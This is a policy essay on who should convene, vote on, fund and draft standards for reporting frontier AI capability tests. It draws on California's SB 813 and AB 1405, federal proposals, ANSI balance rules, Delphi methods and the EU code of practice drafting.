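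The Commission doesn't appear to have created such a taskforce, though parts of the idea exist separately. The EU code requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but not portability. By law, the scientific panel helps develop evaluation methods. The international network publishes guidance for evaluators. No single European body seems to have the job of revising a common evaluation standard every year, and JTC 21 could hardly do it, since one of its standards took more than three years.

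## Deciding who convenes, who votes and who pays

Before anyone can write or update a reporting standard, somebody has to decide who calls the meetings, who votes on the text and who pays. Companies can set their own standards, a body with members from several kinds of organisation can draft them, or public officials can decide after taking advice. In 2026 California's legislators considered such a mixed body, then gave the job to officials.

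### The case for and against each arrangement

Company standards have speed and knowledge in their favour. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis for California legislators, quotes Anthropic's argument from 2024 that nobody yet knew which standards AI systems should meet, and that the way to learn was to build a prototype of a testing regime. A company can revise its own reporting rule in a week, and a bad rule spoils only that company's reports. But it can drop an item just as quickly once the item becomes embarrassing. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for mandatory outside testing and for a power to block unsafe releases, so at least one large developer no longer thinks voluntary testing is enough. (A company can support mandatory tests and still hope to write the rules for them, as Anthropic did with its draft federal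 bill.)

On a mixed body, an evaluator, a virologist and a developer can catch each other's omissions. But such a body has the same drawbacks as JTC 21, the European standards committee on AI. Members agree most easily on vague wording, and large companies can afford to send the most people. Voters also can't remove its members.

Officials answer to elected politicians, and they can make a rule binding and overrule a party that has a conflict of interest. But they may not know enough to recognise slanted advice, and the next government can reverse their decisions. They also have interests of their own. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) opens by stating that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in the state. A governor who publicises that figure has reason both to regulate those companies and to keep them happy.

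### The commission that California dropped

SB 813 changed a great deal on its way through the legislature. An early version would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer with a certified model would have had a defence against lawsuits over harm. By July 2026 the bill would instead have created a seven-member commission to write standards for auditors. The committee's analysis lists the seats as follows, after amendments:

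| Seat | Who would have chosen the member |
|---|---|
| A business with more than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Governor |
| A business with fewer than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Governor |
| An accountant with experience of assurance work on AI | Governor |
| An academic who has researched AI safety | Governor |
| Civil society | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Workers | Senate Rules Committee |
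| The attorney general or a designee | Voters, who elect the attorney general |

Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, wanted no single branch of government to have undue influence, and the two legislative appointments were a response to that. But the governor would still have chosen four of the seven members. No seat was reserved for an expert on weapons or for an organisation that runs capability evaluations. A bank that uses AI could have taken either business seat, so the commission might not have included a frontier developer.

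The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to write standards for health care, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. This is a strong objection to such a wide remit, but it would be weaker if the commission wrote only a reporting rule for a few developers. The Chamber preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of experts over many years, but developers replace their models several times in that period. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow California's usual rule-making procedure, with public notice, comments and court review. The bill didn't make this clear, and any convener should settle it at the start.

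TechNet, a trade association, warned that Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar schemes and that companies could face incompatible sets of "best practices". A common form for capability reports would address much of this objection, because each state could still decide what to do with the answers. In a supporting letter, the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that a standing commission could update standards that would become obsolete if written into the statute.

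### What SB 813 and AB 1405 do

Governor Newsom signed both bills on 9 September 2026. The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in the legislative database of the news outlet CalMatters (*SB 813*, 2026), gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency rather than a commission. By January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If somebody sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit under the act is relevant to the case but doesn't decide it.

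The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It consults everyone else "as appropriate", including academics, unions, consumer groups and standards bodies. The act doesn't set the number of seats, limit any group's share of them or provide for a vote. Seating competitors together makes some sense, since one company's engineers can point out that another's favourite test is too easy. But the engineers all have an interest in a short report, so they won't correct each other on its length.

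Verifiers may supply much of the technical content. An applicant must list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and the agency decides whether the applicant qualifies. This avoids fixing one method for years, but it could leave California with several private standards for the same test, each written by an organisation that earns money from applying it.

Existing standards could also enter the system through audits that companies have already had done for similar purposes, which the agency must accept where practicable. A law-firm summary on Mondaq suggests that these might include audits under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the European Commission rejected for the EU's AI Act. If California's officials accept such audits without carefully checking the differences, they will adopt the judgement of a committee they didn't choose.

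AB 1405 regulates auditors more broadly. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 2029 without registering with the state. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A trial with biology students tests a model rather than a company's controls, so an evaluator could probably run one without registering.

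The law's rules on independence are more detailed than those for the working groups:

- An auditor may not take an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- It may not assign a person who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company during the previous 12 months.
- An auditor may not seek or negotiate a job with the company while working on the audit.

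An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that rule. An auditor who hopes for a job there can therefore say nothing about it during the audit and apply the day after it ends. Accountants in good standing with the state's accountancy board are exempt from some of the independence rules if they meet certain conditions.

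Each audit report must include its scope, results, supporting documentation and limits, the steps needed to fix any deficiencies, and a finding on whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor must sign and date it. These contents are sensible for an audit of controls, but they don't include the comparison group, the number of participants or the model version, so they can't substitute for a standard on capability reports.

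Auditors will pay annual fees to register. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large consulting firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might leave the field. The state can avoid this by basing fees on revenue or by paying part of the cost from general taxes.

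### The September order and the November report

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought the work forward. The new dates are 1 May 2027 for the verifiers' criteria and 1 December 2027 for key work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order also required the agency to convene national experts and report by 16 November on possible changes to the law. One possible change, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), was to have verifiers check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already file.

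Newsom announced the experts on 23 September, which left them 54 days. Their 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. On standards, it mainly recommends that the state, not the companies, set a baseline that every AI company must follow. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that companies should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would be a large change. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators removed mandatory audits from versions of SB 53 and at least three other California bills.

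Four people advised on the report. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University studies AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems. Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study once ran the White House science office. Rob Reich of Stanford studies the governance of technology and was an adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. Jason Goldman held early product jobs at Google and Twitter and was later the White House's first chief digital officer. The panel knew a lot about government and regulation. The published descriptions mention no current work for a frontier developer, which helps with independence. They also mention no background in virology, weapons or running capability evaluations.

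The agency also consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services. Emergency planners know how a chemical release affects a city and how responders cope, but they are less likely to know which step in making a virus most beginners fail at. That gap matters little for the recommendation that the state should set standards, which is mostly about authority, but it would matter a great deal if the same four people had to write the section on biological tests.

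Three of the proposals concern auditors. CalMatters reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical competence. It would consider assigning auditors to companies, so that developers no longer choose their own, and would add a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay auditors.

Licensing lets the state remove a bad verifier, but it also lets officials punish one whose findings they dislike. The rules should therefore require officials to give written reasons for removing a verifier, and allow the verifier to appeal. The Gujarat trial gives some support for having the state assign verifiers, though in AI the state would have few organisations to choose from.

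The surcharge would fund CalCompute, a public computing service meant to widen access to AI, rather than independent audits. That might help university groups, who often lack the computing power to repeat a developer's tests, but it wouldn't pay verifiers or members of a working group. A surcharge on fees also makes every paid audit more expensive, and it raises nothing from an evaluator such as METR, which takes no fees for its risk assessments. If the purpose is to support independent scrutiny, a levy on developers' revenue would raise money without discouraging audits.

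CalMatters notes that the report covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, lost jobs and harm to children. The report's coauthors reply that a system of qualified auditors will make it easier to test for those harms later. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* describes the governor, a likely candidate for president in 2028, presenting the report in Washington as a template for federal law. His motives don't make the proposals wrong, but he won't be the one to carry them out. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work quickly with legislators on incident reporting and on a power to shut models down. It is less clear whether he also wants the state to write testing standards, and the recommendation has no legal force until legislators act.

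### Three federal approaches

The White House accord of September 2026 is an almost pure example of company standards. It is voluntary, and according to the Associated Press it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A signatory that publishes a capability report without naming the comparison group breaks no law. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reported that founders and investors at a San Francisco technology event were delighted with the government's hands-off approach. Their enthusiasm is understandable, because they would bear the cost of stricter rules.

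Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, leaves the decisions to officials who consult very little in public. The order covers AI models' skill at cyberattacks, and developers take part voluntarily. Mingyan Liu explains in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that national-security officials develop a classified set of tests, and that a model above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House announced its framework for evaluating models in August but did not publish it.

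Some secrecy is reasonable because it keeps the tests usable. Liu objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake. She suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and restrictions on outside work keep them from depending on developers' money. But they depend on the agencies that sponsor them, so they would be better at finding technical errors than at telling a sponsor that its threshold is wrong.

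California could end up with a similar concentration of power. If one agency wrote the baseline, licensed the verifiers, assigned them to companies and judged their reports, it would have little reason to look for faults in its own standard. Splitting these jobs between two agencies would be somewhat less efficient, but it would give one of them a reason to look for those faults.

In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate and whether the developer follows them. In exchange, the draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far but predicted that both parties in the House would resist it. If the draft passed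 in that form, it could stop California from adopting its own baseline.

The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for AI legislation without making it likely. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats hold 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Bills that the old Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027, including the Frontier Act, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

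### Balance rules and blocking votes

American standards bodies have long experience of stopping one group from running a committee. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits these bodies, and the conditions in its *Essential Requirements* include a balance of interests. For safety-related standards, usually no interest category may hold more than a third of the seats. For other standards, no category may hold a majority. Each body defines its own categories but has to consider at least producers, users and people with a general interest.

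On a committee of 24, developers could hold eight seats under the safety limit and 12 under the other. A standard on reporting weapons-related tests sounds like a safety standard, but a developer could argue that it only governs paperwork. The convener should state in the founding document which limit applies. Under the rule, a body that lacks balance has to try to recruit the missing groups, but it doesn't automatically have to stop work.

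ANSI asks for consensus, meaning more than a simple majority but not unanimity, and a common threshold is two-thirds. On a committee of 24 that is 16 votes, and the number of members who can block a proposal is

24 − 16 + 1 = 9.

Blocking a proposal takes nine votes, so even eight developers, the most that the safety limit allows, can't do it alone. But suppose a committee has six developers and three members who are listed as independent: a professor whose laboratory runs on one developer's computing credits, an evaluator waiting for permission to test another developer's next model, and a consultant with a developer among her clients. If these three vote with the developers, the proposal fails, even though the committee looks well balanced.

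Absent members can have the same effect. The table assumes that all six developers attend and vote no together.

| Situation | Votes cast | Votes needed | No votes that block | Extra no votes the developers need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 members vote | 24 | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| Three others are absent; the rule requires 16 votes | 21 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Three others are absent; the rule requires two-thirds of votes cast | 21 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
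| Seven others are absent; the rule requires two-thirds of votes cast | 17 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Developers advise but have no vote; all others vote | 18 | 12 | 7 | 7 |

If a proposal always needs 16 votes to pass, every absence counts as a vote against it. Requiring two-thirds of the votes cast is safer, as long as the committee also has a quorum of 18. Six developers then can't block a proposal by themselves by voting no, and they can't stop the meeting by walking out if everyone else stays.

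Taking away the developers' votes gives much more protection against hidden ties. Suppose each of the other 18 members has a 10% chance of depending on a developer in a way nobody has disclosed. The chance that at least three of them do is about 27%, and the chance that at least seven do is about 0.1%. These figures assume that the members' ties are unrelated. If several members share a funder or employer, the second figure is too low.

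The power to block a rule matters more in this field than the power to pass one, because developers usually benefit from keeping the discretion they have without a new rule. Once a strong rule exists, the same blocking power lets a small group stop others from weakening it, but also from updating it.

### Setting up the committee

A convener with legal authority should probably combine two of the arrangements, with a mixed committee drafting and voting on the rule and an agency making the final decision and publishing its reasons. If the committee misses a fixed deadline, the agency writes the rule from the material it has. Members then can't preserve the status quo by voting to block a rule, so those who want no rule at all have some reason to help write a workable one.

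Seats should follow the knowledge that a reporting rule needs. One possible division of the 24 is:

| Category | Seats |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 4 |
| Owners of large computing clusters | 2 |
| Third-party evaluators | 4 |
| Academic groups | 4 |
| Domain experts, including biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons | 5 |
| Standards bodies and government measurement institutes | 2 |
| Civil society and workers | 3 |

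The first two categories count as one for balance, because several cluster owners train models or sell computing power to those who do. Together they have six seats, so they would need three more votes to block. If they filled all eight seats that the ANSI limit allows, they would need only one more. More than one office should make the appointments, so that no politician picks a majority.

Whether the six company members should vote depends on whether the standard will be legally binding. If it will be, they can be advisers who attend every meeting, see every draft and put their objections on the record. Companies will dislike this, and some may share less, although an agency with legal powers can demand the most important information. If the standard is voluntary, developers who had no vote may ignore it, so giving them six votes is a reasonable concession to get them to adopt it.

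Besides naming their employers and, if they are consultants, their clients, members should declare any income, grants, free computing, model access, shares and job talks that involve a developer or cluster owner, both their own and their employer's. SB 813 already includes a duty for verifiers to report each year on changes in their funding that affect their independence, and the same duty would suit committee members. The convener should then count the developers' votes again, including every member who would lose something important by displeasing a developer. If the new total reaches nine, the committee needs different members or a different voting rule.

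Job changes need their own rule, as a case from California shows. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which SB 53 built on. He also co-wrote, with Ziosi and others, the Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement that act, published on 10 November 2026. Eight days later he was commenting on the state's new recommendations as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the job affected either report, and neither report had legal force. But a drafting committee should require members to tell the chair on the day that job talks begin, and to stop voting from then on. A ban on joining a developer for a year after leaving the committee would be stronger, but it would drive away people with few other potential employers, so it might be best to apply it only to the chair.

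Members with other conflicts can join the discussion but not the vote. A virologist who wrote one of the candidate tests shouldn't vote on whether the rule recognises it, though she may be the best person to explain it. Recusal can't cover every general interest, because then evaluators could never vote on testing and developers could never vote on anything. The voting rule also has to account for recusals. If six members step aside and the committee still needs 16 votes, any three of the remaining 18 can block a decision. If the threshold is two-thirds of votes cast, it takes seven members to block one.

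The chair decides what reaches the agenda and when discussion ends, which can matter more than a vote. The agency should appoint a chair from outside all seven categories who has had no recent income from a developer or an evaluator. It should be able to dismiss the chair only for stated reasons. The EU used independent chairs for its code of practice. A chair who can't vote has less to gain from taking sides, and the 24 members can reach a two-thirds decision without the chair's vote.

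Payment decides who turns up. ANSI's rules forbid undue financial barriers to taking part, but they don't pay anyone's wages, and a company engineer attends on salary while a union researcher or a retired weapons chemist may attend for nothing. In the division above, 16 members come from categories other than companies, standards bodies and government institutes. If each works 30 days a year and gets $1,000 a day, the bill is

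16 × 30 × $1,000 = $480,000,

before travel and staff. That is between 5% and 10% of what California expected to spend each year on the 2025 version of its auditor scheme. Split equally among five large developers, it would come to $96,000 each, about 0.02% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which SB 53's heavier duties begin. The state should collect the money under a fixed formula and pay the members itself, so that no developer can reduce its contribution because it dislikes a draft. Members whose employers already pay for their time should get only their expenses, and everyone else should get the same daily rate, including those who vote against the agency's preferred text.

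## Drafting the text and settling disagreements

A committee of 24 developers, evaluators, weapons experts and others will probably agree on more than its members expect. If it starts from a finished draft, the members won't discover this, because they will argue over the draft's wording, and whoever wrote it will have an advantage. A convener can ask each party privately what it would accept before anyone writes a clause, then use the meetings to settle the remaining disagreements.

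### The Delphi method

The usual way to settle disagreements over the text is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. An organiser sends a panel a list of statements, and each member rates them. The organiser then sends back a summary of the ratings, often with the reasons people gave, and everyone rates the statements again. Members don't know how any particular colleague voted, so they can change their minds without embarrassment, and a company engineer can disagree with her employer's official position.

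The organiser should define agreement before the first round, because anyone who has seen the results may be tempted to pick whatever percentage makes them look good. *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026), on robots that remove blood clots, used a threshold of 80%. Questions that reached 80% agreement were final and left the questionnaire, and the rest went back to the panel with their current level of agreement.

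Suppose 40 people rate the statement "A report must say what the comparison group could use" from 1 to 9, and a rating of 7 or more counts as support. In the first round, 31 people (78%) support it, just short of the required share. The comments show that several opponents test models without human participants and thought the rule would force them to recruit some. The organiser adds "if the test compared groups of people", and 37 support the new wording. The disagreement was only about the wording, and the organiser found that out without holding a meeting.

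An 80% rule can hide the opposition of an entire group. Suppose the 40 people are 10 academics, 10 company staff, 10 evaluators and 10 officials. If eight of the evaluators reject a statement and everyone else supports it, it passes with exactly 80%, even though most of the people who run the tests oppose it. The organiser should therefore publish the results for each group and send the committee any statement that a majority of one group rejects, for discussion. The organiser should not drop such statements automatically, because that would give the company staff a veto.

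Low participation can also make agreement look stronger than it is. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) describes a Delphi process with six rounds and an initial panel of 60. Between 46% and 70% of the panel took part in each round, and in the last two rounds the organisers kept only items with more than 80% agreement. If the panel still had 60 members in the round with 46% participation, about 28 people answered, and 23 of them, or 38% of the panel, could have been enough to keep an item. People whose employers pay for their time are more likely to keep answering, so the convener should pay the others for each round as well as for meetings.

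A Delphi process can include far more people than a committee. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, had 272 experts rate risks over three rounds. But a large panel doesn't help if ten of its members answer to the same manager, as one expert found among delegates to a European standards committee. The organiser must know who gave each rating but shouldn't tell the panel, and should limit how many members come from any one employer.

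Whoever writes the list of statements also has a lot of influence, since the panel can't agree on an item that nobody proposed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a system for making AI test results easier to compare. Its review of evaluation practices fed into a Delphi process on evaluation standards. The literature behind the system overrepresents English-language work and work on frontier models. The researchers also interviewed 12 people they found through their own networks. Six worked in industry and four in government, and seven of the 12 were in North America. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed critical viewpoints. An organiser can reduce this problem by letting panel members add statements in the first round.

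### What a Delphi study of AI evaluation found

A two-round Delphi study in 2026 surveyed four groups on good practice in AI evaluation: academics and civil society, AI companies, auditors and evaluators, and government institutes and regulators. According to the study's summary, participants agreed on 27 practices and on 73 of 109 more detailed sub-items. They were split over piloting (trying out an evaluation on a small scale first) and over externally verifiable readiness checks, which confirm that an evaluation is fit to run and leave evidence that an outsider can inspect.

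The study appears to be the one behind Evals-Consensus, an initiative to build agreement on evaluation practices. AI Evaluation Digest's newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the initiative as having a preregistered protocol, meaning that the organisers published their plan beforehand. People could nominate themselves as participants, which opens the process to outsiders but also attracts people promoting a cause or selling a service. According to the newsletter's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the initiative then held a public consultation and published guidance on constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement of support. The signatures show support for the guidance in several sectors, but people who disagree with a statement don't usually sign it, so the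 Delphi ratings are better evidence of how much opposition there is.

About a third of the sub-items (36 of 109) didn't reach agreement. This is what one would expect from the standards committees, where people accept a general recommendation and then argue about the details. So a convener should ask the panel about the details. Forty people may all agree that reports should describe the test conditions, but a drafter also needs to know whether they agree that reports should state the number of attempts.

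Incentives could easily explain a split over piloting and readiness checks, but so could each group's experience. Pilots and checks take time before a release, which costs a developer money, and outside verification would bring evaluators more business. As for experience, company staff can rerun an automated test overnight, so a pilot may seem pointless to them. An evaluator with four days of access to a model may want a pilot because a failed run could use up most of that time, or may oppose one because there is no time for it. Academics who run studies with people routinely run pilots and rarely have a release date to meet.

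Knowing which group someone belongs to is therefore not enough to identify the reason. It is better to ask separately whether a pilot finds serious faults and whether a rule should require a pilot. Someone who says that pilots find serious faults but should not be required is probably objecting to the time or money they take. The organiser can also ask whether people would accept the requirement if the government paid for the pilot and developers had to allow time for it. If an objector would accept it on those terms, the objection was about time or money. Many people in this field have changed jobs, and their views offer another clue. If former company staff at a government institute still think like their old colleagues, experience is the more likely explanation.

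Simple arithmetic can help with the factual part of the disagreement. Researchers running a laboratory trial with 153 novices expected 18.8% of the participants without AI to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. In a pilot of 20 people without AI, the chance of seeing at most one success would be about 62% if the true rate were 6.6%, and 9% if it were 18.8%. Researchers would thus have a better-than-even chance of learning from the pilot that the tasks were too hard. But the pilot would also add about 13% to the number of participants and could take weeks of laboratory time. The evaluators and the companies could both cite these numbers, which at least narrow the argument about piloting to whether the early warning is worth the extra participants and time.

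### How the EU wrote its code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the largest attempt so far to write such rules in public. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and drafting began in September 2024. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) describes four expert-chaired working groups with nearly 1,000 stakeholders from industry, civil society and academia. Participants gave feedback in plenary sessions and workshops, and companies that make general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs.

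The first draft of the code appeared in November 2024, the second in December and the third in March 2025. The drafters missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 May. Andrews notes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission published the final text on 10 July, three weeks before the act's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code in August, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*.

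Publishing several drafts had a clear advantage over the closed drafts of a standards committee, because anyone could compare versions and see what had changed. But the pace left little time to answer comments. The first two drafts came out five weeks apart. If 300 of the participants had each sent ten comments on the first draft, each of the 13 experts would have had to handle about nine comments every working day while also writing the second. With that workload, somebody has to sort and summarise the comments, and the summaries can determine which objections the drafters take seriously.

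### What happened to the duty to use outside evaluators

The provision on independent external evaluators changed between drafts. The first draft called for independent experts to test models before release. By the third draft, companies were to obtain independent external assessments of systemic risk, including model tests, before putting a model on the market, unless they showed that the model was safe enough.

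The final text keeps the duty but narrows it from assessments of the risk as a whole to evaluations of the model. An outside evaluator could report that 9 of 20 students succeeded without having to judge whether the developer was right to call that risk acceptable.

The final text also has two exceptions. A company doesn't need an external evaluator if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable model that has already gone through the process. It also doesn't need one if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

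Both exceptions have legitimate reasons. Retesting a slightly modified model can waste scarce specialists' time, and sometimes no suitable evaluator exists. But a company could offer such poor access or so little time that every good evaluator refuses, and then truthfully report that it had found nobody. The AI Office can guard against this by asking to see the terms of the call and the reasons evaluators gave for declining.

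It is harder to establish why the duty became narrower, because the text doesn't record who asked for the change or why the chairs agreed to it. The chairs may have decided that a few small organisations couldn't assess everything, or that outsiders should measure and leave the judgement to companies and regulators. Companies may have pressed for the change. If the chairs had published a paragraph explaining each important change, critics could have argued with their reasons instead of guessing at their motives.

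### Complaints about privileged access

On 30 April 2025, between the third draft and the final text, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, published an investigation of the drafting. It was based on interviews and lobby papers. Euronews (2025) reported their conclusions that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and "weakened the rules around advanced AI". CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that the groups said had privileged access.

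One of the lobby papers came from Meta. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes Meta's complaint that the second draft was "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in the EU. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. Some participants shared the campaigners' concerns. The European Writers' Council, which had taken part in the drafting on behalf of authors, called the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

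Nemitz and Oueslati made a more specific complaint at the end of June. They wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the process was ending. The timing matters because the third draft was the last one open to public comment. If a company secured a change in June, the other 1,000 or so participants would have first seen it in the finished code.

Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported on 4 June that the two campaign groups were about to complain to the European Ombudsman that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. The independence of the 13 experts would matter less if people with a stake in the text decided what reached them. A convener should apply the same disclosure rules to support staff as to voting members.

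Little is known about any official answer to the complaint. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported the groups' claim that the Commission had not responded. There is still a reasonable case for the separate workshops. Developers know what a test costs and which details a rival could exploit, and they won't discuss either in front of 1,000 people. A drafter who never heard this in private might write a rule that doesn't work. But the case is weaker for meetings without published notes, and for any meeting about what the rule should require rather than facts only the companies know.

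The evidence that developers had more access is fairly strong, since the separate workshops were part of the official process. It is harder to show that this access changed the text. A provision can become weaker because a company lobbied against it or because the objection was correct, and the published drafts look the same either way. Nor did the companies get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final code, although Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI did. (A refusal doesn't prove that the code was strict, because a company may refuse to sign a weak one too.)

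The convener should aim to make this kind of argument easier to settle. The chairs could have held the same workshops and, within a week, published who attended, which provisions they discussed and what the companies asked for, leaving out trade secrets. They could then have offered evaluators and civil-society groups a meeting of the same length on the same provisions.

### Answering comments with reasons

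Many agencies invite comments, but some then publish a final text without showing whether anyone read them. It would be better to number each substantial comment and publish a reply stating what the drafters changed, or why they changed nothing. If 200 people send the same letter, one reply is enough.

Good comments make this easier. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, was sent by a group of researchers on 31 March 2026 in response to the American draft guide to automated tests. It gives the researchers' affiliations and cites their own research on how reliably AI agents perform. A drafter can check that research and explain why it does or doesn't justify a change. A comment that only calls a draft "overreach" gives the drafter nothing to check, so the drafter should ask which clause goes too far and what burden it would impose.

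The convener should also enter every private approach in the public log, with trade secrets and hazardous details removed. A letter from a foreign government, a call from a chief executive to a minister, or a request during a workshop can affect a rule more than a formal comment. If drafters can't explain a change by pointing to an entry in the log, they should either add the missing entry or reverse the change.

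Any important change made after the last public draft should get its own round of comments. Two weeks would usually be enough. Companies may object to the delay, but they would also benefit from the chance to respond if an advocacy group had proposed the change.

### Recording dissent

Some disagreements will remain after every round. *FUTURE-AI* (2023), a set of guidelines for AI in healthcare, shows one way to deal with them. After a survey, the organisers took the points of contention back to all the experts. These included whether to evaluate a tool at several medical centres or locally, and whether developers must always test it against deliberate attacks. Better wording resolved several of the disputes, and the organisers documented and summarised the rest for later discussion.

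The government institutes that met in San Diego in December 2025 also listed their open questions separately. According to UK AISI, one was what information evaluators should share, given that some of it could help people replicate dangerous capabilities. Another was how flexible a template for evaluators' reports should be. Attendees thought templates could be useful but didn't reach consensus on this question, and it is close to the central difficulty in writing a reporting standard. The institutes could leave it open, but a legislature that needs a reporting form can't for long, so somebody has to choose a template and explain the choice.

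For a binding rule, members who lose an argument should be able to publish a short statement alongside the text, explaining which clause they oppose, why, and what evidence would change their minds. The last part is the most useful because others can check it later. For example, if an evaluator predicts that companies will use the exception for failed searches at least once in every three releases, officials can count the cases after a year and see whether she was right.

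Published dissents have drawbacks. A company might use its own dissent in a lawsuit against the rule, and other members may concede less if they know the company will object publicly anyway. But without a published dissent, the people who later revise the rule may assume that everyone agreed, and the losing side will take its complaint to the press, as the European Writers' Council did.

### Disputes of fact and disputes of interest

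Members of a drafting committee often present objections based on their interests as factual ones, because "it can't be done" is more persuasive than "we would rather not pay for it". The chair should ask each side what it would expect to see if it were right. If the answers differ, the committee can look for evidence. If they don't, more research won't help, and somebody with authority has to choose.

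The table applies this to objections that a draft rule on biological tests might attract.

| Objection | What the dispute is about | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| There are too few qualified evaluators | Fact | Publish a call with fair terms and count the qualified replies |
| Describing the comparison group would reveal a trade secret | Mostly fact | Have the company show officials the sentence it would publish and explain what a rival would learn |
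| Outside tests would delay a release by a month | Fact about the length, interest about the cost | Check the dates of earlier tests, then let the agency decide whether the delay is worth it |
| Details of the test settings are a waste of space | Fact | See how much scores for the same model differ when the settings do |
| A 15-point rise in success isn't alarming | Partly fact, partly how much risk the public should bear | Have experts estimate the harm, then let an accountable official decide |

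*Evaluation Cards* provides some evidence on test settings. It compares results from seven sources for MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Of the 172 models with scores from at least two sources, 90 had scores within five percentage points of each other and 82 had scores that differed by more. One model, QwQ-32B, scored 76.4 according to one source and about 12 according to another. The most likely explanation is that people ran or graded the test differently, and a reader who saw only one of those scores would have no reason to suspect a problem. After these results, it is hard to argue that the settings don't matter, though a developer could still dispute how much detail is enough.

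Some factual disputes won't be settled before the drafting ends because the evidence takes too long to collect. The committee can then write both versions of the clause, have the agency choose one for a fixed period, and require developers to record the data that would settle the dispute. For example, if nobody knows whether pilots are worth running, the rule could require them only for biological tests and have developers report what each pilot led them to change. The losing side has a reason to cooperate because the data might show it was right.

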